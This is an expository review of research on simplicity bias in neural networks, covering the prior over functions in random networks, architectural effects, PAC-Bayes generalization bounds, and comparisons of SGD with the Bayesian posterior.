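For a randomly initialized network that takes the 784 pixels of a black-and-white MNIST digit as input, the nearest string with a different label is 4.3 pixel flips away. Flipping pixels at random takes about 260 flips to change the label. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the nearest differently labeled string is one flip away, and random flipping finds one after two flips on average. De Palma and colleagues also trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, and after training the distance from random strings to the nearest differently labeled one was still close to 4.3.

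Parity changes whenever any single input bit is flipped, so its probability under this prior is exponentially small in n, even though a short program can compute it. In this case, a function's sensitivity predicts its probability better than its compressibility does.

The theorem applies to long strings and wide layers. For seven inputs, the formula gives a distance of 0.76 flips, which is less than one flip and so imposes no restriction. Even with 50 inputs, an exhaustive search found a differently labeled string one flip away in 45% of cases. The distance grows with n but shrinks as a fraction of the input. Four or five pixels out of 784 is still a small change, which De Palma and colleagues consider consistent with adversarial examples, where tiny alterations to an image make a trained network misclassify it.

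### Networks without the bias

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) repeated the seven-input experiment with the same ReLU units and layer sizes, using 10,000 draws and inputs of −1 and +1. One function came up in more than 10% of the draws, while Zipf's law gives the top function only about 1%. The probabilities of the most common functions therefore seem to depend on the setup more than the good fit to Zipf's law suggested.

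They then replaced ReLU with erf, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. Repeats became rarer as the weight variance increased, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice in ten thousand draws. This doesn't show that the 2^128 functions are equally likely, because a function with a probability of one in a million would probably not repeat either. Their analysis of infinitely wide networks gives better evidence.

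In that limit, a random network's output before thresholding is

f(x) = Σ_S √μ_|S| · ω_S · χ_S(x)

where χ_S is the product of the inputs in the set S, |S| is its degree, and the ω_S are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The values μ_0 to μ_7 therefore determine how much each degree contributes. For the ReLU network, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the variance, so a typical network is almost constant. An erf network without bias terms has only odd degrees. At small weights most of its variance is in degree 1, so it favours low-frequency functions even though symmetry makes all its functions perfectly balanced. Larger weights spread the variance more evenly across the odd degrees.

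With 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the odd degrees have the same μ, so the parity of all seven inputs contributes as much, on average, as any single input. The 128 input combinations form 64 opposite pairs. The two members of each pair get opposite outputs, and which one is positive is in effect decided by an independent fair coin toss. The prior is therefore uniform over the 2^64 functions that change sign when all the inputs do, and it has no simplicity bias apart from that symmetry.

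Yang and Salman did prove that any fully connected network of this type still has a weak bias, in that a higher degree never has a larger μ than a lower degree of the same parity (μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 and so on, and likewise for the odd degrees). But the values can be equal, as they are in the 32-layer network, so this does not guarantee any useful preference for simple functions.

Mingard and colleagues reply that these settings are deep in the chaotic region, where successive layers drive similar inputs apart. They expect that networks using erf or the similar tanh function can reach this region, but that ReLU networks most likely cannot. If they are right, the architectural claim still holds for ReLU networks, but simplicity bias is not a property of all neural networks.

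### Which design choices matter

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested many more designs. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting function in three ways: its average frequency, the average order of the polynomials needed to represent it, and its Lempel-Ziv compressibility. The three measures were closely correlated. The table gives the main results.

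| Design choice | Complexity of the random network |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth or weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Wider layers | No effect |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size for all activations |
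| Residual connections | Among the lowest levels for all activations, regardless of depth |
| Gating (multiplying internal values together) | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

ReLU is unusual because doubling its input doubles its output. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant rescales the final output but leaves its sign unchanged, so the labels stay the same. Tanh is nearly a straight line for small inputs and nearly a step for large ones, so larger weights change the kind of function the network computes. Layer normalization removes this dependence on weight size by rescaling the values before each activation. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which lets information bypass the nonlinear steps that would otherwise build up complexity.

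Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. They fixed the input weights of a layer of sine units so that each unit represents one frequency. With random parameters, the network's outputs look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization may have become popular partly because they favour simple functions, which suit much real-world data. If so, the architectural claim applies to designs selected through decades of trial and error, and the success of common networks is little evidence about an arbitrary architecture. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also treats activation functions as essential to the bias, and notes that it can be a handicap, for example when a network has to represent sharp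 edges in an image.

The effect of depth on the simplicity of ReLU networks depends on how simplicity is measured. Mingard and colleagues found that entropy falls with depth. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Lempel-Ziv complexity rises from a single unit to two hidden layers, probably because the network can express more functions, and then falls. Teney and colleagues found almost no change. Yang and Salman found that the share of variance in a given degree peaks at a certain depth, which is greater for higher degrees. These studies use different inputs, but their definitions of simplicity also matter. Teney and colleagues' frequency measure leaves out the constant part of the function, so a network that becomes nearly constant as layers are added may not score as simpler.

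### Transformers

In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention multiplies internal values together, which should raise complexity, while layer normalization and residual connections should lower it.

Teney and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2, a language model with 12 transformer layers. For each new set of random weights, they gave the model one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had it repeatedly add the most probable next token until it had produced 100. The average Lempel-Ziv complexity over 1,000 such sequences was relatively low. It fell when they replaced the standard GELU activation with ReLU and rose with SELU, tanh or sine. Increasing the scale of the normalized values generally raised it, and greater depth magnified the differences between activations. These results largely match the pattern in the simpler networks, although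 Teney and colleagues could not explain some irregularities in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine.

The experiment is weaker evidence about P(f) than the counts for Boolean functions, because it measures one sequence per random network, generated by repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as input, whereas P(f) concerns the network's response to every possible input. A complicated function can still produce a repetitive sequence when each token is the most probable one. The result shows that design choices affect how regular an untrained transformer's text is, but it does not show how the prior distributes probability over the functions a transformer can compute.

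## How a simple prior leads to low test error

A preference for simple functions in untrained networks does not by itself explain accurate predictions on new data. The explanation also depends on how many functions the learner tries. A learner that tries an enormous number will probably find one that fits the training set by accident and is wrong elsewhere. A prior that gives the right function a high probability makes this unlikely, because the learner then tries few functions before finding one that fits.

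### Counting the guesses

Take a function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs. It gets m randomly chosen training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With an error of 10% and 100 examples, that is about one in 38,000. Now suppose a learner chooses among N functions that were fixed before the data arrived. The probability that at least one function with an error above ε fits by accident is at most N e^(−εm). If we set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε, we find that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits the training set has an error of at most

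[ln N + ln(1/δ)] / m

The guesses in guess and check don't depend on the data, so it could draw its random networks in advance and go down the list until one fits. Let p be the prior probability of the target, the function that produced the labels. The target turns up after about 1/p guesses on average, and since it always fits, the search ends there at the latest. Guess and check therefore behaves like a learner choosing among about 1/p functions, rather than among all the functions that the network can compute, which would make N hopelessly large. Its error scales as ln(1/p)/m. Pakman and colleagues credit this argument to two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

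The limit on the error depends on the logarithm of p, the target's prior probability, so it rises slowly as p shrinks. With 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, the error is at most about 2% if p is one in a million, and about 3.5% if p is one in a trillion. Both figures allow for the chance that the target turns up late. If p is 10^−300, the limit is 70%, which is too high to be useful.

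A small change makes the argument independent of guess and check. Instead of treating all functions alike, give each function f its own share δP(f) of the failure probability. The same calculation then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every fitting function has an error of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) attributes this bound to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. The bound holds however the learner found f. If SGD ends at a function with a high prior probability, that function probably generalizes, even if SGD does not behave like a random sampler. The bound does not establish whether SGD ends at such functions.

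### A bound from the probability of the training set

For a network that classifies photographs, any single function has such a tiny prior probability that the last formula is no help. A better bound pools all the functions that fit. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Valle Pérez and colleagues used the following version for two-class problems:

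−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the expected error of one random draw from the posterior, and P(S) is the prior probability of fitting all m training examples. The bound fails for at most a fraction δ of training sets.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, δ is 0.01, and a random network fits them all with probability 10^−400. Then ln(1/P(S)) is 921 and ln(2m/δ) is 14.5, so the right side of the bound is 935.5/9,999, or 0.094, and the error is at most about 9%. A learner with no bias fits them all with probability 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3010, which makes the right side 0.695 and the error limit 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Both probabilities are too small for guess and check to ever finish, but the network has a lower error limit because the correct labels are much more probable under its prior than under a uniform one.

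The formula is easier to understand if the examples arrive one at a time. P(S) is then a product of m factors, each the probability that a random network fitting the earlier examples also gets the next one right. If 10,000 factors multiply to 10^−400, their geometric mean is 10^−0.04, or 91%. The bound roughly guarantees that the final accuracy is at least this average.

The bound can be misleading because the average includes the early examples, when the learner has seen the least data. For example, if a network predicts the first 1,000 labels at chance and the other 9,000 perfectly, its error is close to zero by the end, but the bound is 6.8%. A second network that is right 95% of the time throughout has a bound of 5.1%, which is smaller even though that network ends up predicting worse. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) describes state-of-the-art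 PAC-Bayes bounds for deep learning as having limited connections to both generalization and P(S).

### How the bound compares with trained networks

In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) ran more than 1,000 experiments on five image datasets with 19 architectures, ranging from simple fully connected networks to large convolutional ones such as ResNet-50. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they varied the number of training images, and for MNIST and CIFAR-10 they also replaced some labels with wrong ones. They estimated P(S) from the NNGP, so the calculation didn't involve SGD.

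The bound was tight enough to be a reasonable guide to the measured error. It was higher for harder datasets and corrupted labels, and it fell with more training data at roughly the same rate as the error. It also reproduced differences between architectures, such as those between networks using two kinds of pooling (merging neighbouring values in a convolutional network). Some earlier bounds do much worse on such tests. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite work showing that certain bounds based on the size of the weights increase with the number of training examples, while the true error decreases.

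The bound is proven only for random draws from the posterior. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, argues that the bound's success with SGD would be surprising if the optimizer were an important source of bias. This success is reasonable evidence that the match between prior and data explains much of the variation in error between datasets and between architectures, but weaker evidence that the optimizer adds little. If SGD cut the error of every network by a third, the bound would still be valid and would follow the same trends. The bound also gives the same value for every optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and it doesn't capture the effect of a network's width. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements, and the optimizer is the only one they place beyond the scope of their bound.

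### Weakening the bias on purpose

All of this evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to change a network's simplicity bias and measure whether generalization changes too. This is difficult in ReLU networks because the size of the initial weights hardly affects the prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025; the published version of the 2023 preprint) instead uses tanh networks, where larger initial weights put the network in the chaotic regime and weaken the bias.

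Their main network had seven binary inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. They drew the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w, which they varied from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior was nearly the same as that of a ReLU network. For each target function, they used a variant of SGD to train 1,000 networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. They stopped training each network when it made no errors on those inputs, then tested it on the other 64.

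The targets varied widely in Lempel-Ziv complexity, from 31.5 to 143.5 in the detailed comparisons. For scale, a constant function scores 7, and the highest score among 10^8 functions chosen uniformly at random was 179.

| | σ_w = 1 | σ_w = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | Spread almost evenly over levels of complexity | Mostly complex functions |
| Test error, simple targets | Far below chance | Much higher than at σ_w = 1 |
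| Test error, very complex targets | Poor | Poor |
| Most common function after training | Usually simpler than the target | Usually more complex than the target |
| Complexity of fitting functions (one target, 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples) | None above about 70 | None below about 70 |

A learner that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit has an expected error of 50% on every target. The two networks in the last row of the table had the same architecture and learned from the same target, but the functions they found hardly overlapped in complexity, so training did not make up for the weaker prior.

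SGD starts from the initial weights, so changing σ_w changes the path of training as well as the prior. A network at σ_w = 8 starts from a complex function, and perhaps SGD stops at the first nearby function that fits the training data. We would expect worse generalization whether the cause is the prior or the starting point.

Mingard and colleagues partly address this by predicting the outcome of training from the prior alone. Let P(K) be the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, and ε(K) the typical error of the most accurate functions at that level. The predicted share of trained networks at each level is then proportional to

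P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

The first factor depends only on the untrained network, and the second depends only on the data. The predictions captured the main features of the measured distributions for both kinds of network, across different targets and training set sizes. They changed little when Mingard and colleagues computed ε(K) from one function per level or from 50, instead of the usual five. Sampling from a Gaussian process also gave similar distributions. However, the method is crude. It compares only levels of complexity, so it would not show whether SGD prefers the better functions within a level.

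The same pattern appeared in fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which drive the network further into the chaotic regime. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the strongly biased networks. The prediction from P(K) can't be made for networks this large, so these results support the explanation only by analogy with the small system.

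### Why the bias has to be so strong

The network at σ_w = 8 is still heavily biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produces the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. This bias is not enough for low test error because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so only a prior that falls as 2^−K gives every complexity level the same total probability. If the prior falls more slowly, the total probability at each level grows exponentially with K, and complex functions hold most of the probability.

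A simplified calculation shows how a simple prior affects learning. Suppose there are exactly 2^K functions at each complexity level K from 1 to 127, which accounts for almost all the functions of seven inputs, and the target has complexity 30. A complex function unrelated to the target matches all 64 training labels with probability 2^−64. The table compares the target's prior probability with the combined prior probability of the complex functions that fit the labels by accident.

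| Prior of each function | Target | Accidental fits | Odds after 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 2^−K | 2^−37 | about 2^−64 | 130 million to 1 for the target |
| Proportional to 2^−K/2 | 2^−80 | about 2^−64 | 80,000 to 1 against |
| Uniform | 2^−128 | about 2^−64 | 2^64 to 1 against |

In the middle row, the target is over 100 trillion times as probable as the average function, but the other functions that fit the training data are still far more probable in total. It would take about 80 examples for the target to match their combined probability, compared with 37 in the first row. Under the uniform prior it would take all 128, leaving nothing to predict. More data can therefore make up for a weaker bias. Consistent with this, larger training sets in the experiments helped the networks at σ_w = 4 and 8 more than those at σ_w = 1.

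A hard limit on complexity would also work, if one knew where to set it. Mingard and colleagues gave an otherwise unbiased learner 100 training inputs and allowed it only functions up to a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learner usually could not fit the data. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and rose steadily as they raised the limit further. The same limit made little difference to the network at σ_w = 1, because the network seldom found functions much more complex than the target even without a limit.

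They could not make the bias much stronger than it is in ordinary networks. If the prior fell much faster than 2^−K, moderately complex targets would become very hard to find.

### When the target is not simple

The no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning, from the 1990s, seem to rule out any general advantage for simplicity. Training on 64 of the 128 inputs leaves 2^64 ways to label the rest. If all are equally likely to be correct, half of them label any given new input 1 and half label it 0, so every method has an average error of 50%. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others.

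The theorem is correct, but doing well on simple functions need only slightly raise the average error on the rest. If a learner made perfect predictions for every target with a complexity of up to 60 in the simplified count above, its average error on all remaining targets would exceed 50% by less than 10^−20. The objection matters more because a simple prior helps only if the functions we want to learn are in fact simple, in roughly the sense that the network favours. Louis states this condition explicitly. Mingard and colleagues accept in their 2023 preprint that no bias is better than another if we know nothing about the target, but they add that knowing nothing about one's data would be very odd.

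The premise fails in some cases. In the preprint's experiments with five binary inputs, the σ_w = 1 network trained on 16 of the 32 input combinations. It learned the function that copies the second-to-last input. It did less well on another simple function, which outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal and never appeared in 10^8 random networks. On parity, it did worse than random guessing. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 combinations for training, it learned both parity and the equality function well, which suggests that enough data can overcome a low prior probability.

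Evidence that real data are simple is mostly indirect. The preprint cites estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, in about 35. These estimates ignore the labels, so they stay the same when CIFAR-10 is randomly labeled and there is no rule left to learn. P(S) better measures how well the prior matches the data because it takes the labels into account. When labels are corrupted, P(S) falls, which raises the PAC-Bayes bound.

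*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* looks for practical tasks where a different bias works better. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts the shape of that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, so the activation function has to work in general and not just for one network.

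Searching for better activation functions improved very little on ReLU for classifying images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. When the search started from ReLU, it found a function close to GELU. The result was different when the images stayed the same but the target changed, so that the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. The learned activation functions then gave clearly better accuracy than ReLU, and the trained networks computed more complex functions.

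Tables of mixed data, such as dates and categories, gave another example. A small change in an input, for instance from Sunday to Monday, can abruptly change the right answer. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and for some it was low, so ReLU did quite well on those. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that changing the activation function also significantly improved transformers on a sequence-copying task.

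These results support the idea that the bias must suit the target, but they don't show that the prior alone is responsible. Every network in these comparisons was trained by gradient descent, and changing the activation function changes both the path gradient descent takes and the functions random networks compute. Measured complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy either. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

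## Comparing SGD with the Bayesian posterior, function by function

Simplicity bias in the prior can explain low test error only if training preserves it. To test whether it does, Mingard and colleagues trained the same network up to a million times, counted how often training produced each function, and compared the counts with the posterior. Their paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, provides the main evidence for the second part of the architectural claim.

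### Counting trained networks

Nobody can record how a network labels every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues defined a function by its labels on a small test set. For MNIST, they trained networks on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, then recorded their labels for 100 other images. Each trained network gives a string of 100 zeros and ones, and two networks with the same string count as the same function, even if they label other images differently. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

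Their standard network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They estimated P_OPT(f|S) as follows:

1. Draw the initial weights from a truncated Gaussian.
2. Train until the first epoch (full pass through the training set) with no training errors. Discard the run if it never gets there.
3. Record the labels on the test set.
4. Repeat this, usually between 10^4 and 10^6 times, and divide the count for each function by the number of runs.

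### Estimating the posterior

Guess and check is infeasible with 10,000 training images, so the posterior was calculated from the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), the infinitely wide limit of the same network. The calculation depends on the loss function.

With squared loss, the labels become target outputs of −1 and +1. The NNGP's outputs on the test images are still Gaussian once the training targets y are known:

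mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)⁻¹ K_SE

Here K_SS contains the covariances between training images, K_EE those between test images, and K_ES and K_SE those between the two sets. The constant σ², set to 0.002, allows a slight misfit. Drawing 100 outputs from this distribution and replacing each with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise gives one function, and repeating this a million times requires no training.

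These draws are exact for an infinitely wide network with squared loss, but their condition differs slightly from the definition of P_B(f|S). The definition keeps every network with the right training labels, while the formula used for the draws also requires outputs close to −1 or +1. The SGD runs stop as soon as all the labels are right, when the outputs may still be some way from these targets.

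Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, penalizes a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Networks trained faster with it, but the posterior was harder to calculate because Mingard and colleagues required only that the training labels be correct, as in the definition, and that posterior has no exact formula. They approximated it with expectation propagation, a standard method that replaces the posterior over the network's outputs with a Gaussian. The method also estimates the prior probability of any list of labels, so P_B(f|S) is the estimate for the training and test labels together, divided by the estimate for the training labels alone.

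Expectation propagation tends to underestimate the probabilities. To compensate, Mingard and colleagues multiplied them by a constant so that the functions found in training had a total posterior probability of 1. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for a set of radar measurements, and 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. Rescaling doesn't affect the correlation between the SGD and Bayesian probabilities, but it makes the cross-entropy results weak evidence about whether they are equal.

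### How closely the probabilities agree

The cleanest comparison used MNIST, squared loss, and a million samples each from SGD and the NNGP posterior. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. A given function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10^−30.

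The table gives the squared-loss results for several networks. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, which Mingard and colleagues split into two groups. The film reviews come from IMDb, and the network used on them was an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. The radar data describe the ionosphere with 34 measurements per example. The last two columns show how much probability belongs to functions that appeared in both the SGD and the Bayesian samples.

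| Network and data | Test error, trained | Test error, NNGP | Shared functions, share of optimizer probability | Shared functions, share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (SGD) | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Convolutional with max-pooling, Fashion-MNIST (SGD) | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% on one function | over 99% on the same function |
| LSTM, film reviews (Adadelta) | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
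| Fully connected, radar data (Adam) | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% of training labels randomized | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each parameter. The LSTM result comes from only 2,200 training runs, so the small sample probably explains some of the missing overlap. Mingard and colleagues also removed the most common words from the reviews so that individual functions would recur often enough to count.

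With cross-entropy the correlation was still strong, though the points followed the line of equality less closely. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Adding it to a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST reduced the test error from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the probability of the best function found rose under both Adam and the posterior. This supports the architectural claim, because the NNGP calculation involves no optimizer and still reproduced the improvement.

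Sampling finds only the most probable functions. To see the rest of the posterior, Mingard and colleagues took the correct test labels, flipped a chosen number of them at random, and estimated the probability of the result with expectation propagation. The logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly with the number of errors, and the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data can span hundreds of orders of magnitude. The fall has to be steep because low-error functions are so rare. Only about one string of test labels in 10^25 has three errors or fewer, while more than half have between 47 and 53. The estimates are rough, since the probabilities added up to about 0.1 instead of 1. They also describe only the posterior, because SGD never produced the high-error functions, and Mingard and colleagues can only conjecture that its probabilities fall in the same way.

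### Where the agreement weakens

In the last row of the table, the trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the NNGP. They found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of the time they ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. The choice of sampling method clearly matters here, but the result doesn't support the view that SGD is the source of good generalization, because random sampling did better.

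Mingard and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that a function's posterior probability reflects its volume in parameter space, while its probability under SGD depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. When one function's volume is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, its basin is probably larger too. When the volumes are similar, the outcome can depend on details of the training process. Random labels flatten the posterior, so the agreement between SGD and the posterior should weaken, as it did. The argument is heuristic. Its closest parallel is in evolution, where searches through RNA sequences tend to reach the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

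Training set size had a similar effect. As it grew from 1,000 to 20,000 MNIST images, the error under Adam fell from 6.65% to 0.89%, and the correlation with the posterior became tighter. When networks were trained on 1,000 images with squared loss and Adagrad (another variant of SGD), the functions found by sampling the NNGP accounted for only about 40% of the optimizer's probability. The two methods therefore agree best when both make few mistakes.

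Two classifiers that are each 98% accurate must give the same labels to nearly all the images, however they work internally. Mingard and colleagues also found that a few hard images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Ten hard images would allow 1,024 different functions, but ten error rates would then determine the probabilities of all of them. The 913 shared functions therefore provide far fewer than 913 independent confirmations.

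The similar error rates of SGD and the NNGP on the same hard images are still a real finding, but some of those images may be hard for any reasonable classifier. Comparing SGD on one architecture with the posterior of a quite different one would help test this. If the match were equally good, the agreement would reflect the images more than the network's prior. This criticism applies to the agreement on individual functions. It doesn't account for the NNGP's low error, which was achieved without gradient-based training.

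### Small test sets and logarithmic scales

The test sets had to be tiny because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed, as the probability of any particular string shrinks so quickly. A second set of 100 MNIST images gave similar results, and because errors are nearly independent, the results can be extrapolated to some extent to larger sets. But no one has counted functions on a test set of 10,000 images, where almost every trained network would probably give a different string.

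In the cross-entropy comparisons, Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior only for functions that the optimizer found, so the plot would omit a probable function that training never reaches. The squared-loss comparisons avoid this problem by sampling functions from both the optimizer and the posterior. On the radar data, functions that Adam never found accounted for more than half of the posterior probability.

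Test error can also differ greatly even when the probabilities agree to within a factor of ten. Suppose the posterior gives 60% to a function with one error and 40% to a function with three, for an average of 1.8 errors. If an optimizer gives them 90% and 10%, the average drops by a third, to 1.2. Neither probability has changed by more than a factor of four, which is barely visible on a scale covering 30 orders of magnitude.

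A similar effect appeared in the one setting where Mingard and colleagues could sample the posterior directly, the small network with seven binary inputs. They trained it with SGD on 32 of the 128 input combinations. They also drew 10^10 random parameter settings and kept those that fit the training data. For every target they tried, the frequencies from random sampling were of the same order as SGD's. With cross-entropy, however, SGD found the most probable function about twice as often as random sampling did. Because that function dominated, the difference could noticeably change the average test error.

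This experiment is small but valuable because it does not rely on the infinite-width limit. It also confirmed that expectation propagation can badly underestimate probabilities. For the most complex targets, sampling with expectation propagation never produced the same function twice. The targets were all functions that random networks compute fairly often, since otherwise too few guesses would have fit. The experiment therefore did not test targets with low prior probability.

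### Optimizers, batch sizes and longer training

The same method can compare optimizers. The next table shows the test errors of the fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy loss. The architecture, data and posterior are the same in every row.

| Optimizer | Batch size | Error when training stops at first fit | Error after 64 epochs without training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | |
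| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% | |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The highest error is about 2.6 times the lowest, though all are far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order.

Smaller batches gave lower error here, but raising the learning rate had much the same effect. With a batch size of 512 and a learning rate four times as high, Adam's average error was close to its average error with a batch size of 128, and the most common functions had nearly the same probabilities. For the rarer functions, the two batch sizes matched better when the learning rate was the same, so batch size and learning rate are only partly interchangeable.

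With squared loss the trend reversed, and larger batches gave lower error. Small batches therefore don't always give lower error, even when the network and dataset stay the same.

The optimizer's effect also depends on these settings. At a batch size of 128, Adam behaved much like Adagrad, and RMSprop like Adadelta. Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128. Training further after the network first fit the data slightly reduced the error in every case tested and generally brought the probabilities closer to the posterior.

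These comparisons are precise for the 100 test images but may not hold for others. Each image counts for one percentage point, so the difference between Adam and RMSprop at a batch size of 128 is little more than one image per network. The experiments used the software's defaults for most settings and did not tune each optimizer. Mingard and colleagues warn against concluding that RMSprop is better in general.

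### Wide networks are an easy case

A more basic objection is that the networks were wide enough for agreement with a Gaussian process to be expected. When a network is very wide, training needs to change each weight only slightly, and the output is then close to a linear function of the changes:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ0(x) + (θ − θ0) · ∇f_θ0(x)

Here θ0 is the vector of initial parameters, and the gradient ∇f_θ0(x) stays fixed throughout training. The inner products of these gradients for pairs of inputs form the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training in this regime amounts to linear regression on features set by the random initialization.

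For linear regression that starts from random Gaussian weights, gradient descent on the squared loss samples from the posterior, a result Mingard and colleagues cite from earlier work. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the training outputs, until those outputs match the training targets. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. Conditioning the Gaussian distribution on the training data also fixes the directions that the data determine and leaves the others as random as before. The match is not exact when every layer of a wide network is trained, but the test errors of the NTK and the NNGP tend to be close.

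The NTK missed functions that together account for about a third of SGD's probability, while those the NNGP missed account for only a few percent. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the NTK did worse because of its assumption of infinitely small steps. If the trained networks had been fully in this linear regime, the NTK should have predicted their behaviour best, so the agreement between SGD and the NNGP is not just a consequence of the linear approximation. But the comparison covers only wide networks and relatively easy tasks.

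### Feature learning

In most practical networks, training changes the features, meaning the intermediate quantities that the hidden layers compute. For example, an image classifier may develop a unit that responds to cars. The NNGP does not learn features this way, because in the infinitely wide limit, conditioning on the training data leaves the distribution of the hidden layers' weights unchanged. Critics of the claim that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler conclude that SGD must work differently from the NNGP, and expect the two to diverge on harder problems.

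Defenders reply that learned features help a network fit the data but don't make it generalize better. A narrow network with random hidden layers may be unable to fit the training set by adjusting its last layer alone, so it has to change its features. A sufficiently wide network already has enough random features to fit the data without changing them. On this view, sampling only the last layer gives the same posterior as sampling the whole network.

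This holds in the infinitely wide limit but not generally for networks of finite width. Let h stand for the weights of the hidden layers. The posterior gives them the probability

p(h|S) ∝ p(h) × P(S|h)

where P(S|h) is the chance that a random last layer on top of h fits the training set. Hidden layers with useful features make a fit more likely, so the posterior favours them. Freezing the hidden layers at random and sampling only the last one loses this preference. Random sampling of a finite network can therefore learn features without any help from SGD.

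Members of the same Oxford group have since studied how much difference this makes. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on sparse parity, where the label is the parity of a few of the inputs. They used gradient descent with weight decay and Gaussian noise, which in the limit of small steps samples from a posterior that favours small weights and low squared error.

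With 100 training examples, the hidden weights stayed close to the prior. Beyond a critical number of examples, some hidden units abruptly aligned with the relevant inputs. By 1,000 examples, a few units had specialized strongly, while most remained near their starting state. Test error fell rapidly after the transition. The NNGP improved only gradually, with no such transition.

Göring and colleagues attribute the rapid improvement to a feedback process. Units that happen to respond to the relevant inputs receive larger updates, which strengthen their response. As these units reduce the remaining error, the other units receive a weaker signal, and weight decay becomes the main influence on their weights. A theory that treated all the input weights alike predicted the start of the transition but greatly underestimated the gain in accuracy. When the researchers allowed each input's weights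 to have a different variance, the theory matched the measured errors.

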